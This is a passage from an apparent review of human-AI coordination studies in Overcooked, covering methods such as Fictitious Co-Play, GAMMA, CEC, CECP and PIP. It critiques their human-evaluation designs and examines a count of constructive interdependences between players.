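An agent that trains only with copies of itself never meets a partner who circles the kitchen the other way or who is still learning the game. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a remedy called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play. Each started from different random settings, so the agents could settle on different habits. From each training run the researchers kept three snapshots: the untrained agent, one that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners, from useless to expert. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to score well with all of them:

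J(π) = E[ S(π, π′; m) ], averaged over partners π′ in the pool

Here π is the new agent's policy, m is the kitchen layout and S is the pair's expected score. The partners can no longer change, so the new agent has to adapt to them. When paired with an imitation of a human player, the full method, which includes early snapshots of the partners in training, averaged 10.6 soups a game, while a version trained only with finished partners averaged 4.7.

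The researchers then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, four on each of five layouts. They played with five kinds of agent: Fictitious Co-Play, the version without early snapshots, a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, and an agent trained with a model of human play, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. After every second game, participants used a five-point scale to say which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents for each soup, but their preferences did not affect whom they played with next.

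Fictitious Co-Play did better than every alternative on both measures. Each t-value in the table is a difference divided by its standard error.

| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups delivered, t | Preference, t | Preference, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with a human model | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.047 |
| Agent from a population | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.011 |
| Self-play agent | 12.3 | 4.9 | < 0.001 |
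| Version without early snapshots | 14.4 | 3.0 | 0.003 |

The soup score comes from about 456 games per agent, but the preference measure comes from only about 114 preferences for each pair of agents. Allowing for this difference, the advantage over the human-model agent was roughly half a standard deviation in soups and a fifth of one in preference. People preferred the agent they scored more with, but only slightly. The version without early snapshots had the largest gap in score, but the self-play agent had the largest gap in preference.

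People also preferred the human-model agent to the population agent (p = 0.003), although deliveries with the two did not differ significantly. A similar result in the 2021 Hanabi study could not rule out a sizeable difference in score. Here, Fictitious Co-Play beat the two agents by 7.8 and 8.2 standard errors, so these two were only about 0.4 standard errors apart, and with this many games the data rule out an average difference of more than about a sixth of a standard deviation. The preference therefore provides information that the average score does not.

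Strouse and colleagues suggest that the preference may arise because people stand still for much of the game. Agents trained only with each other rarely encounter this, but the human-model agent had trained with a partner that often stood still too. Nobody tested this explanation, and the participants' comments cannot confirm or rule it out, because people wrote them at the end about all their partners together. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck, but did not identify which agents these were.

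### GAMMA and two disagreements with the score

Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent for the partners in its pool, but a real person may resemble none of them. Liang and colleagues therefore generate new partners with a method called GAMMA. It trains a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, on recorded games. The network compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, z, that represents the player's style, and learns to predict the player's next move from z and the game so far. New values of z produce new partners, including blends of the recorded players. A separate agent trains with a newly generated partner in every game.

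The recordings can come from agents or from people, and a variant called GAMMA HA uses both. It learns mainly from agents' games, adjusts the network with a small number of human recordings, and then draws z from near the average human style.

Eighty people played 60-second games with nine agents in random order. After each game, participants rated coordination, which Liang and colleagues included because people can make up for a weak agent. Participants also answered three other five-point items on whether the agent had adapted to them, was human-like and was frustrating. The two layouts were Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes and lets a player ruin a soup by putting the wrong ingredient in the pot.

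The table compares agents trained directly with each source of partners to agents trained with partners that GAMMA generated from the same source. MEP is a population trained with a reward for variety, and CoMeDi is a population whose members learn incompatible conventions. PPO+BC trains the agent with a simple imitation of human players.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
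|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings (PPO+BC) | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

GAMMA HA scored highest on both layouts, with 91.1 and 93.1 points. Ratings of coordination mostly followed the scores, with two exceptions.

On Multi-strategy Counter, people rated PPO+BC+GAMMA more favourably than PPO+BC although they scored about eight points less with it (p = 0.075 after correction). One comment each from two people suggests a reason, though Liang and colleagues do not say which layout the comments concern. One person wrote that PPO+BC "did everything by himself" and overlooked the onions they had put on the counter. The other called PPO+BC+GAMMA very collaborative, even though they had only put out onions and the agent had done the rest. Both agents apparently did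 most of the work, but only PPO+BC+GAMMA used what its partner contributed.

The second exception is CoMeDi, which people rated highly on Counter Circuit even though its score there was seventh of nine. Liang and colleagues instead contrast the ratings with its poor score on Multi-strategy Counter, where it never learned to use tomatoes. That comparison is weaker evidence that ratings and scores differ, because the agent may simply have played better on Counter Circuit. One participant was lukewarm, calling the agent helpful but not fully cooperative.

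The uncertainty in the scores is hard to judge. One reported p-value is about 10⁻¹¹³, which is too small to follow from the published means and standard errors if each of the 80 people played at most one game with each agent on a layout. The tests may have counted more observations than there were games, in which case the scores are less precise than they appear.

### Cross-environment Cooperation, where the orders differ

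Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept the training partner the same and varied the kitchen. Their agent trains in self-play, but on a new layout each time:

J(π) = E[ S(π, π; m) ], averaged over layouts m

It is not obvious why this should help with new partners, since the agent still plays only with copies of itself. The researchers illustrate why with a game in which two players earn points by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, two copies of an agent can settle on a private convention, such as one always going up and the other always going down. That convention fails when the squares and starting positions change in every game, so the agent has to respond to where its partner is going.

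For Overcooked, they wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They excluded the five standard layouts from training to test the agent on kitchens it had never seen. They also made a second version, CEC-Finetune, by training the agent a little longer on the test layout.

Eighty people took part, 40 on Counter Circuit and 40 on Coordination Ring. They played 200-step games with the two new agents and several older ones, in random order, and answered seven questions after each game. The most important competitor was E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict what the partner will do. Unlike the basic CEC agent, E3T had trained on the test layouts.

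People scored highest with E3T but rated both new agents above it. The difference between CEC-Finetune and E3T was significant (t = 3.12, p < 0.01). Agents that had trained on a different single layout could barely cooperate, and people also found them the most frustrating.

People rated the CEC agents as the most adaptive and consistent and the least frustrating. The basic CEC agent also had the fewest collisions with people. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep out of its partner's way, which helps in almost any kitchen, and that adapting to people can cost points when they play badly. If so, E3T's lead should shrink among skilled players, which the researchers could check by grouping the games by player experience.

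Collision counts are useful because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. However, an agent that does less work has fewer chances to collide, and CEC's pairs delivered fewer soups than E3T's. Collisions per soup would be a fairer comparison, but even that would measure only whether an agent avoids interfering, since it could avoid every collision and still ignore each onion its partner offered.

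### Combining varied partners with varied kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two approaches in a method called CECP. They trained several agents in self-play on changing kitchens, kept early, middle and late snapshots as partners, and then trained a new agent with those partners on changing kitchens:

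J(π) = E[ S(π, π′; m) ], averaged over partners π′ and layouts m

The new agent also had to predict the game's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does, so the task encourages the agent to keep track of its partner. Jha and colleagues had tried a different combination of varied partners and kitchens, but it did poorly on the standard layouts.

The study had 73 participants. Each was assigned to one of the two layouts from the 2025 study and played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. After each game, participants responded to seven items on a five-point scale. Two were overall judgements of how much they had enjoyed the game and how well the agent had coordinated with them. The other five were about whether the agent had adapted to them, behaved consistently, seemed human, often been in the way, or frustrated them.

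This time the same agent, CECP, led on both measures. It scored significantly more than every alternative, including the CEC agent that people had liked in 2025. It also received the highest ratings for adapting and the lowest for frustration and getting in the way. Zhang and colleagues highlight these three items when discussing the survey and say little about the others, such as enjoyment and overall coordination.

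The questionnaires also covered whether the agent adapts, which a person can easily misjudge. In the GAMMA study, one participant put onions on a counter, saw the agent do the same and concluded that it had "learned about my behavior". The participant may have been right, but an agent that always puts onions there would have made the same impression.

Zhang and colleagues compared CECP's choices in the same situation with different partners. In one example, one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, CECP tends to use the nearer pot, since the partner can be expected to add the last onion there. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to complete the fuller pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking. Across all five standard layouts, its choices depended on its partner's level of training more than chance would explain.

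Those partners were other agents, and the evidence for people is weaker. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a partner's skill from CECP's internal state, then applied it to the games with people. Participants it classed as the most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship was loose. This shows that CECP's internal state contains some information about a person's skill. A further analysis could test whether people rated the agent higher for adapting in the games where its behaviour changed most.

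### A partner who is often out of sight

In the standard version of Overcooked, the agent can see the whole kitchen. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that see only their surroundings. Its human study used Burrito-PO, another cooperative cooking game, in which the agent sees a window of 7 × 7 cells centred on itself. The paper's method, PIP, builds on GAMMA's generated partners. It adds separate predictions of where the partner is and what the partner will do next. The agent uses these predictions to choose its moves.

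Sixty-six people played with three anonymous agents, PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, in random order. GOAT is a later method that searches for generated partners its agent plays poorly with. Participants completed a survey after playing with each agent and ranked all three at the end by how easy they were to cooperate with. PIP had the highest average score, the most first-place rankings and the highest rating in each of the survey's six categories.

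The scores and people's opinions clearly agree, but with only three agents, two unrelated measures would put the same agent first one time in three. The ratings in the six categories also aren't independent, since someone who found an agent easy to work with would probably rate it well on most of them. The ranking adds more because people had to compare the agents directly.

Another test by Yang and colleagues, run only with simulated partners, helps explain the score. They switched off the message carrying PIP's predictions about its partner and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The score fell most with the partners that were most often out of sight. Having people play with both versions would show whether they notice the difference too.

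### Why the numbers cannot be compared across papers

The five studies used similar methods, as the table shows. All of them presented the agents in random order.

| Study | People | Kinds of agent | Game | Questions | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | Overcooked, 300 steps (1 minute) | 1 preference, five points | After every two games |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | 9 | Overcooked, 60 seconds | 4 items, five points | After each game |
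| Jha and colleagues | 80 | 7 | Overcooked, 200 steps | 7 items | After each game |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | Overcooked, 200 steps | 7 items, five points | After each game |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | 3 | Burrito-PO | Survey in 6 categories, then a ranking | After each agent, ranking at the end |

Some items have the same wording, such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions", which appears in both the 2024 study and Zhang and colleagues' survey. Even so, an agent that averages 4.1 in one paper is not necessarily better than one that averages 3.8 in another, mainly because people judge an agent partly against the others they have just played with.

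Suppose someone gives an average partner 3 out of 5 and adds or subtracts a point for one that is clearly better or worse. The same agent would get a 4 in a session with weak partners and a 2 in a session with strong ones. The 2025 study included two agents that could hardly cooperate on the test layouts, so any competent agent would have looked good beside them.

In 2021, Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent trained with a human model on both score and preference. But in the GAMMA study, it had the lowest score of nine agents on Counter Circuit, about half that of PPO+BC, which was also trained with a human model. The 2021 study also used Counter Circuit, so the choice of layout alone does not explain the reversal.

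The results reversed partly because the two teams used the name "Fictitious Co-Play" for different agents. Strouse and colleagues trained with snapshots from 32 self-play runs, while Liang and colleagues used 8. In Strouse and colleagues' simulations, reducing the number from 32 to 8 lowered the average from 10.6 soups to 9.1, which is too small a drop to explain the whole reversal. The human models also differed, since the 2021 model learned from half of five recorded games per layout and Liang and colleagues had more recordings. A rating of "Fictitious Co-Play" therefore applies to one team's version, trained with a particular amount of data and computing.

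A study may test several agents trained with the same method. Liang and colleagues trained five agents with each method and drew one at random for each game. Zhang and colleagues drew from eight. This is good practice because one lucky training run cannot decide the result, but the small number of agents limits the precision of a method's average rating. If the five agents' true average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the method's average would have a standard error of at least 0.22 points, however many people took part.

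Ratings also depend on how experienced the participants are. Almost half of those in the GAMMA study described themselves as Overcooked novices. A novice may be grateful for an agent that takes over, while an experienced player may find it annoying. The 2021 Hanabi study found differences of this kind, and the mix of novices and experienced players may vary between online samples.

Ratings would be easier to compare across studies if every study included the same trained network, on the same layout, as a reference agent. Researchers could then report how much higher or lower people rated each new agent than the reference. Differences in the participants and the other agents would still affect the comparison, but less than they do now.

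### Order effects

People get better at the game during a study, and Liang and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of games played. A fixed order would therefore favour the agents that came later. Random order prevents a systematic advantage, but it does not guarantee balance in a small sample. In the 2025 study, 40 people on each layout played with seven kinds of agent, so each kind would come first for about six people on average. By chance, one kind could easily come first for three people and another for nine.

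A balanced design, such as a Latin square, would avoid this. The researcher prepares a set of orders in which every agent appears equally often in every position, and assigns the same number of people to each order. Some versions also make every agent follow every other agent equally often, because a decent partner may seem excellent right after a terrible one. Researchers who have already used random orders can still add each game's position and the previous agent's identity to their statistical model.

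People also have nothing to compare the first agent with when they rate it. Someone who gives it the top rating of 5 cannot rate a better second agent any higher. Strouse and colleagues' preference question avoids this by asking people to compare two partners directly, but it may favour the most recent partner, as a similar question did in Mayer and colleagues' second experiment. Random order keeps this bias from favouring any one method, but the preferences become noisier.

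### Single items and very short games

The seven items in the 2025 study had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.87. By the formula given earlier, this implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between items. If the items all measure one general impression equally well, a single item has a reliability of about 0.5, so about half of the variation in its answers comes from something other than that impression. Its correlation with any other measure would then be about 70% of what it would be with a perfectly reliable scale. A weak relationship between one rating and the score may partly reflect this noise.

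Averaging the items helps, but the average may not measure cooperativity. An agent that stands in a corner throughout is "consistent in its actions", and an agent can be human-like but unhelpful. A high alpha means only that the answers correlate, but Jha and colleagues take theirs as support for using the ratings to judge their agents. Including two very bad agents probably raised alpha, since people would have rated them poorly on almost every item.

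The item "The agent frequently got in my way" has an advantage over the more general items because it describes something a researcher can count. If people agreed with it more after games with more collisions, that would be evidence that it measures what it is supposed to. Jha and colleagues had both the ratings and the collision counts, and on average, people agreed with the item more for agents that had more collisions. Comparing ratings and collisions game by game would be a stronger test.

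All these answers describe very brief encounters. In the 2021 study, participants earned an average bonus of $6.74 at 10 cents a soup, which works out to slightly more than three soups per game. One soup more or less would therefore change a typical score by about 30%. Someone rating an agent after one such game has seen it help with three or four soups at most, so a single blockage could shape their whole opinion.

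Short games are especially unsuitable for judging adaptation. Zhang and colleagues found that the skill of a simulated partner became easier to infer from CECP's internal state as the game went on. An agent that needs time to learn about its partner may have little time left to use that knowledge. People also need time to understand the agent, and many in these studies were still learning the game. Their ratings are best treated as first impressions and may not predict how they would feel after an hour, when an agent's early mistakes might matter less and its fixed habits might become tiresome.

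Participants could play longer with fewer agents in about the same total time. Nine one-minute games could become three games with each of three agents, with a rating after every game. The researchers could then see whether opinions settle, and whether agents that adapt gain more from the extra time than agents that do not.

### Researchers testing their own methods

In all five studies, the researchers had developed one of the methods tested, and people judged it favourably. Participants had no stake in whose method won, but researchers choose which older methods to include, how much effort to spend on training them, which layouts to use and which results to emphasise. A new method that people disliked would also be less likely to lead to a paper.

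In the GAMMA paper, Liang and colleagues write that GAMMA HA beat the most competitive older methods by 60% and 43%, but their table of scores shows advantages of only 20% over MEP on Counter Circuit and 9% over PPO+BC on Multi-strategy Counter, and the second is not significant. They quote participants' comments, mostly negative, about three of the four older methods, but none about MEP, the strongest of the four on Counter Circuit. In an earlier set of human results, included in an appendix and labelled "outdated", one version of GAMMA HA scored just 34 points on the harder layout. The researchers then found a setting that improved it. Fixing a method that fails is sensible, but researchers rarely put the same effort into the older methods.

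Jha and colleagues state in their abstract that their method beats competitive alternatives with real people both "quantitatively and qualitatively". Their method did score higher than Fictitious Co-Play, but not higher than E3T, as they state clearly in their more detailed discussion. The disagreement between the score and the qualitative measure is the most interesting part of the human study.

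The later studies provide only limited independent confirmation. Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques worked on GAMMA, Cross-environment Cooperation and CECP, so three of the five studies share two researchers and much of a questionnaire. Yang and colleagues are a separate team, but they compared GAMMA with their own method and retrained it for a game in which the agent sees less. A team with no method of its own could run a more convincing comparison by obtaining the trained agents from their developers, fixing the questions and analysis in advance, and publishing every rating and comment.

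## Counting acts of mutual reliance in Overcooked

A person can enjoy a high-scoring round of Overcooked in which neither player used anything the other had prepared. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) argue that the score cannot reveal this and that questionnaires give only limited insight into it. They instead count, from the record of each game, how often one player's action made a later action by the other possible, with a result that served the goal. They had people play with four kinds of agent in two kitchens. The count rose with the score in the kitchen where neither player could make soup alone, but the two were almost unrelated in the kitchen where either player could. The peer-reviewed version (2026) appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

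### Tasks that require cooperation

The study relies on an older distinction from automated planning research. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a solvable task as requiring cooperation if no available agent could complete it alone. For example, delivering a package to an address in another city may need both a truck and a plane, because the truck cannot fly and the plane cannot drive to the door. Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a task requires cooperation is computationally intractable in general, but in a small kitchen you can tell from the floor plan.

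The Forced Coordination layout requires cooperation because neither cook can cross to the other's side. One can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving counter. A soup takes three onions and a dish, so four objects have to pass over the counter between them for every delivery.

In Counter Circuit, either cook can walk around the ring-shaped kitchen and do every job, and *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) notes that the layout does not explicitly require cooperation. But passing onions over the central counter is quicker, and according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), a perfect score depends on it. The cooks can therefore deliver some soups without cooperating, but they have to cooperate to deliver as many as possible.

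A task can require two agents without requiring them to interact. In one of Zhang and Kambhampati's examples, two packages start at the same place and have different destinations, and all the roads out are one-way. A truck that has delivered one package cannot return for the other, so the task needs two trucks, but neither depends on anything the other does. A truck and a plane do interact if the truck can collect a package only after the plane has brought it to the airport. Biswas and colleagues count this kind of dependence.

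### From two actions to a constructive interdependence

The count uses STRIPS, a 1971 notation for planning problems. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must be true before someone can take it) and its effects (the facts it changes). The table gives a simplified description of a person passing an onion to an agent in Counter Circuit.

| Step | Action | Main precondition | Main effect |
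|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person takes an onion from the dispenser | The person's hands are empty | The person holds the onion |
| 2 | The person puts it on the counter | The person holds the onion | The onion is on the counter |
| 3 | The agent picks it up | The onion is on the counter | The agent holds the onion |
| 4 | The agent puts it in a pot | The agent holds the onion | The soup contains the onion |

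Two actions by different players are interdependent if the earlier one brings about a precondition of the later one. If player j acts at time t₀ and player i acts k steps later, the condition is

add(a_j, t₀) ∩ pre(a_i, t₀ + k) ≠ ∅

where add lists the facts that an action makes true and pre lists its preconditions. Steps 2 and 3 meet this condition, because the person made it true that the onion was on the counter and the agent needed that fact to pick it up. Steps 1 and 2 do not count because the same player took both.

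Many such pairs achieve nothing, so Biswas and colleagues add two conditions. One is that the pair must be goal-reaching, which they check by following the object through all its later states. Here the onion ends up in a soup, so the pair passes. It would have failed if the agent had carried the onion to another counter and left it there.

The pair must also be non-looping, meaning that the giver does not get the object back later in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before. Without this rule, two players could raise the count by handing one onion back and forth. A pair that meets both conditions is a constructive interdependence, and any other interdependent pair is non-constructive.

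The non-looping rule is strict. Suppose the person passes an onion to the agent, the agent passes it back, and the person passes it over again for the agent to cook. The first exchange breaks the rule because the giver gets the onion back, and the other two break it because the receiver has already held the onion. All three count as non-constructive, even though the onion ends up in the soup and the last exchange may have corrected a mistake.

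### What happened when people played

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students at their university, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Of the 36, 23 said they were not familiar with Overcooked. The study used four agents: COLE, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP. All four had trained with a varied pool of partners to score as high as possible. COLE trains most often with partners that others coordinate badly with. The study ran on an experiment platform that came with COLE.

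The table gives the averages for games with people. An "unanswered offer" is an object that the person put where the agent could have used it, but that the agent did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependences | Offers unanswered | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependences | Offers unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38% |
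| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.10 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.55 | 12.05 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.34 | 7.06 | 37% |

COLE's teams scored about a third more in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination, but had a sixth as many constructive interdependences. The correlation between the score and the number of interdependences was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where the score accounted for less than 4% of the variation in that number. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation when the task requires it, but not when cooperation is optional.

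The layout's design largely explains the first half of this conclusion. Each soup earns 20 points and requires four objects to be passed, so the number of constructive interdependences should be about a fifth of the score. Dividing the four agents' scores by five gives 11.37, 8.82, 12.11 and 7.07, almost exactly the published averages. The count therefore adds very little to the score in Forced Coordination. The match confirms that the counting works as intended, but the correlation is not independent evidence that a high score reflects a cooperative agent. A correlation of only 0.81 is even surprising, given how closely the averages follow this rule.

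The fit is worse in games without people. Two copies of COLE earned 200 points in Forced Coordination, which requires delivering ten soups and passing at least 40 objects, but the table for those games lists 30.43 constructive interdependences. Either the count missed some exchanges, perhaps because of the strict rule about loops, or the two figures come from different sets of games.

The Counter Circuit result is more informative because teams there could raise their score with or without exchanges. COLE's teams made nearly four soups per game with fewer than two constructive interdependences. Passing every onion over the counter would have produced more than eleven. Although the correlation between score and count was 0.19, it is about 0.79 across the four agents' averages in the table, and COLE had both the highest score and the highest count. Four agents are far too few to establish whether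 better-scoring agents cooperate more than others. Chance also has a large effect on each game's count when most games contain two or fewer constructive interdependences, which lowers the count's correlation with anything else.

Dividing by the number of soups changes the order and puts the lowest-scoring agent, Fictitious Co-Play, first. Its teams had 0.86 constructive interdependences per soup, compared with 0.67 for HSP, 0.50 for COLE and 0.37 for MEP. Neither version is clearly right, because the total is higher for productive teams, while the figure per soup can make a team look cooperative because it made very few soups.

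The clearest case of equal scores with different counts comes from agents paired with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP pairs each earned 120 points by making six soups. COLE's pairs worked largely by passing objects and averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences, while HSP's pairs worked largely separately and averaged 1.82.

### Offers that agents left unanswered

Where cooperation was optional, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's offers. This is more direct evidence that the agents cooperated poorly than a low total of acts of mutual reliance, which could also mean that the person never tried to pass anything.

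An unanswered offer is not always a refusal. In this analysis, putting an onion on the counter is a "trigger" because the partner could pick it up next. But a player can carry only one object and may put an onion down to free their hands for a dish. Someone may also put out more onions than the pots can hold, or put one out just before time runs out. In the game record, these cases look the same as deliberate offers.

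Forced Coordination gives a rough idea of how often offers fail for such reasons. The agents there could earn nothing without using what people passed them, yet they left 37 to 41% of offers unanswered. Some of those failures were probably the agents' fault, but the result still suggests that the agents' tendency to ignore people's onions in Counter Circuit accounts for only part of the 70 to 98%.

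To test agents with a partner whose intentions were known, Biswas and colleagues wrote a script that did nothing but put onions on the central counter. Its partner only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play took none of the onions and earned no points. COLE ignored 89% of the offers and its team earned 36 points, while MEP ignored 76% and its team earned 43.33. The script could contribute only through its onions, and COLE and MEP mostly fetched their own.

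| Agent with the script | Score | Constructive interdependences | Expected if both followed the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36.00 | 0.60 | 4.43 |
| MEP | 43.33 | 0.83 (1.83 in the text) | 6.59 |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives two figures for MEP, 0.83 in the table and 1.83 in the text, both far below the expected 6.59. MEP took up about a quarter of the offers, which fits 1.83 better, since 1.83 is 28% of the expected number and 0.83 is only 13%. But an onion the agent picks up does not always end up in a soup, so this comparison cannot show which figure is correct.

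The table's results may come from far fewer games than the 50 it is supposed to average. Each soup is worth 20 points, so 50 games cannot average 43.33 points, but six games, or any multiple of six, can. The expected number is zero for the two agents that earned nothing, so it seems to depend on each team's score, and it does not show how many exchanges a fully cooperative partner would have managed in the same time.

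### What participants said

Biswas and colleagues also gave participants a six-item questionnaire, which they report in an appendix. On average, people felt that the agents responded to them and tried to cooperate, which seems hard to reconcile with the agents ignoring most of their offers.

The platform on which they built the study has its own questionnaire, in which players rate three statements from 1 to 7 after each game: "The agent and I have good teamwork", "The agent is contributing to the success of the team" and "I understand the agent's intentions". *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* took these largely from Hoffman's collection. The statements elicit an overall impression, and a player can agree with all three after a game in which the agent made soup alone. By contrast, a player's belief that the agent responded concerns events that a researcher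 can look up in the game record.

The t-tests on the questionnaire treat 169 ratings from at most 31 people as independent, and the 2021 Hanabi study seems to have the same problem. In the worst case, the t-values would be about 2.3 times too large, and only the strong effects would remain significant after correction.

The ratings and the counts may also cover different games. With four agents and more than five ratings per person, the 169 ratings probably cover both kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the agents took up about 60% of what people passed to them, so participants who felt the agents responded were largely right. The ratings would contradict the counts only if people gave similar ratings in Counter Circuit, where agents ignored most offers. Separate averages for the two kitchens would show whether they did.

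Even then, people might have had good reasons for their answers. An agent that moves aside, or works at the other pot, is responding to its partner without using their onions. People also tend to agree with statements, and most of these participants were new to the game. A beginner who is busy finding the dishes may not notice that an onion has been on the counter for half a minute. Some players do notice. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study complained that an agent had overlooked the onions they put out.

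Biswas and colleagues do not report a game-by-game comparison of ratings and counts, which would be the most useful analysis. If people who had more of their offers ignored rated the agent as less responsive, the questionnaire would be picking up real differences in responsiveness, even if the ratings were too high on average. If the two were unrelated, the item would be a poor measure of responsiveness as the count defines it. To test both the count and the ratings, researchers could also replay a game to the participant, stop at each unanswered offer and ask whether it was meant as one.

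### What the count leaves out

Suppose two cooks in Counter Circuit each take one pot, make complete soups on their own side, and keep out of each other's way. They pass nothing, so they have no constructive interdependences, the same count as two cooks who ignored each other completely. But dividing the work sensibly is a form of cooperation, and some players will prefer it. In Mayer and colleagues' target game, people liked agents that left their targets alone, and one of the most popular agents kept to its own half of the area. Every agent in that game would have scored zero on this count, because catching one target does not make another catchable.

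A low count in Counter Circuit therefore has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have ignored its partner, the two may have divided the work, or the person may never have tried to pass anything. The last is unlikely in this study because the figures for unanswered offers show that people put out plenty of objects. To distinguish the other two, a researcher would have to check whether the players' routes and choices of pot depended on each other.

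The total also does not show who adapted to whom. Fictitious Co-Play left 98% of people's offers unanswered, yet its teams averaged 0.97 constructive interdependences per game. If the person had started all of these, they would have had to make about 60 offers per game, which is hardly possible. Most of these probably came from people picking up things the agent had put down. A person who works around an inflexible agent can therefore raise the count, just as they can raise the score. Reporting the number of exchanges in each direction would solve this.

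*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does separate the two roles, in a version of the game for language-model agents. Each agent has its own part of the kitchen and only one knows the recipe, so they have to ask each other for help. For each task, the researchers wrote out every correct sequence of actions. A request counts as correct if the requested action would move the partner further along one of these sequences, and a response counts as correct if it does the same. One score is the share of necessary exchanges an agent initiated correctly, and another is the share it responded to correctly.

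This method also gives an agent no credit for collaboration that does not help. But it depends on tasks with few enough correct solutions to list, and no people took part. Every task requires collaboration, so the scores don't measure whether an agent would collaborate when it could do the task alone. Biswas and colleagues found the biggest difference between score and count in that situation.

Measuring constructive interdependence takes less preparation than listing correct sequences, but it still requires a symbolic model of the task, which fully describes the objects and the preconditions and effects of each action. Overcooked suits this because it has few kinds of object and the simulator records every change. A robot in a real kitchen would first have to recognise from video that a person had put something down for it.

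The result also depends on what the model includes. A cook can enter a square only if it is free, so stepping aside makes the partner's next move possible. A model that listed free squares as preconditions could count this as an interdependence, but Biswas and colleagues follow the objects that become part of a soup, so they do not count it. A cook who adds the third onion to a shared pot also makes the partner's work possible if the partner then serves the soup. The paper's worked example involves a counter, and the totals in Counter Circuit are low, so Biswas and colleagues probably did not count shared pots, or pairs rarely shared one.

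Information is even harder to include. In Hanabi, a player may play any card at any time, so a hint is never a precondition for a play, even though a good team depends on hints. The model would have to treat knowledge as a precondition and specify what each player knew. That brings back the problem of implied meanings, which the convention gap is meant to measure.

Despite these gaps, the count distinguishes helpful actions from aimless activity better than simpler behavioural measures such as idle time. An agent that carries onions around to no purpose has very little idle time, but it gains no constructive interdependences unless its partner uses those onions. Developers can also use the count to find particular moments in the game, such as when an agent walked past an onion, which they cannot do with a questionnaire average.

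### Adding the count to the reward

All four agents had trained only on the score, so they had no separate reason to learn to pass objects. Biswas and colleagues explain that when several strategies work, an agent may settle on working alone before it has explored the cooperative ones. Carrying an onion to the pot works from the start, but putting it on the counter earns nothing until a partner learns to pick it up. The partner has no reason to learn this until onions start appearing there.

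In a preliminary experiment, they trained Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP again with a bonus:

r_modified = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

Here r_task is the ordinary reward and r_teaming is a bonus based on constructive interdependences. Over 5 million timesteps of training, all three methods produced steadily more constructive interdependences with the bonus, while the number hardly changed without it. Scores remained similar with and without the bonus.

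The size of the bonus may explain why the scores held up. If each constructive interdependence counts as 1 and each soup as 20, passing three onions and a dish adds 1.2 points to a soup, or 6%. That is enough to decide between two strategies that work about equally well, but too little to make up for choosing a much slower one.

The earlier proposal to reward Hanabi agents for varied or mutually dependent moves risked letting an agent earn the bonus with pointless moves. The definition here partly guards against this, because an onion earns the bonus only if it ends up in a soup, and the players cannot collect it again by passing the same onion back and forth. But they can still pass an onion that one of them could have carried just as quickly, and with the bonus, this would count as an improvement.

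The published results are learning curves, so they show how the agents behaved during training but not with people. An agent could learn to exchange onions with its training partners and still ignore a person who puts them in a different place. Because it gets a bonus for exchanges, it might also take an onion that the person put down only for a moment, and people in Mayer and colleagues' game tended to reject partners that took things the person was about to use. A test with people would need to record both how many offers the new agents accept and how often players object.

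## Two questionnaires built to measure perceived cooperation

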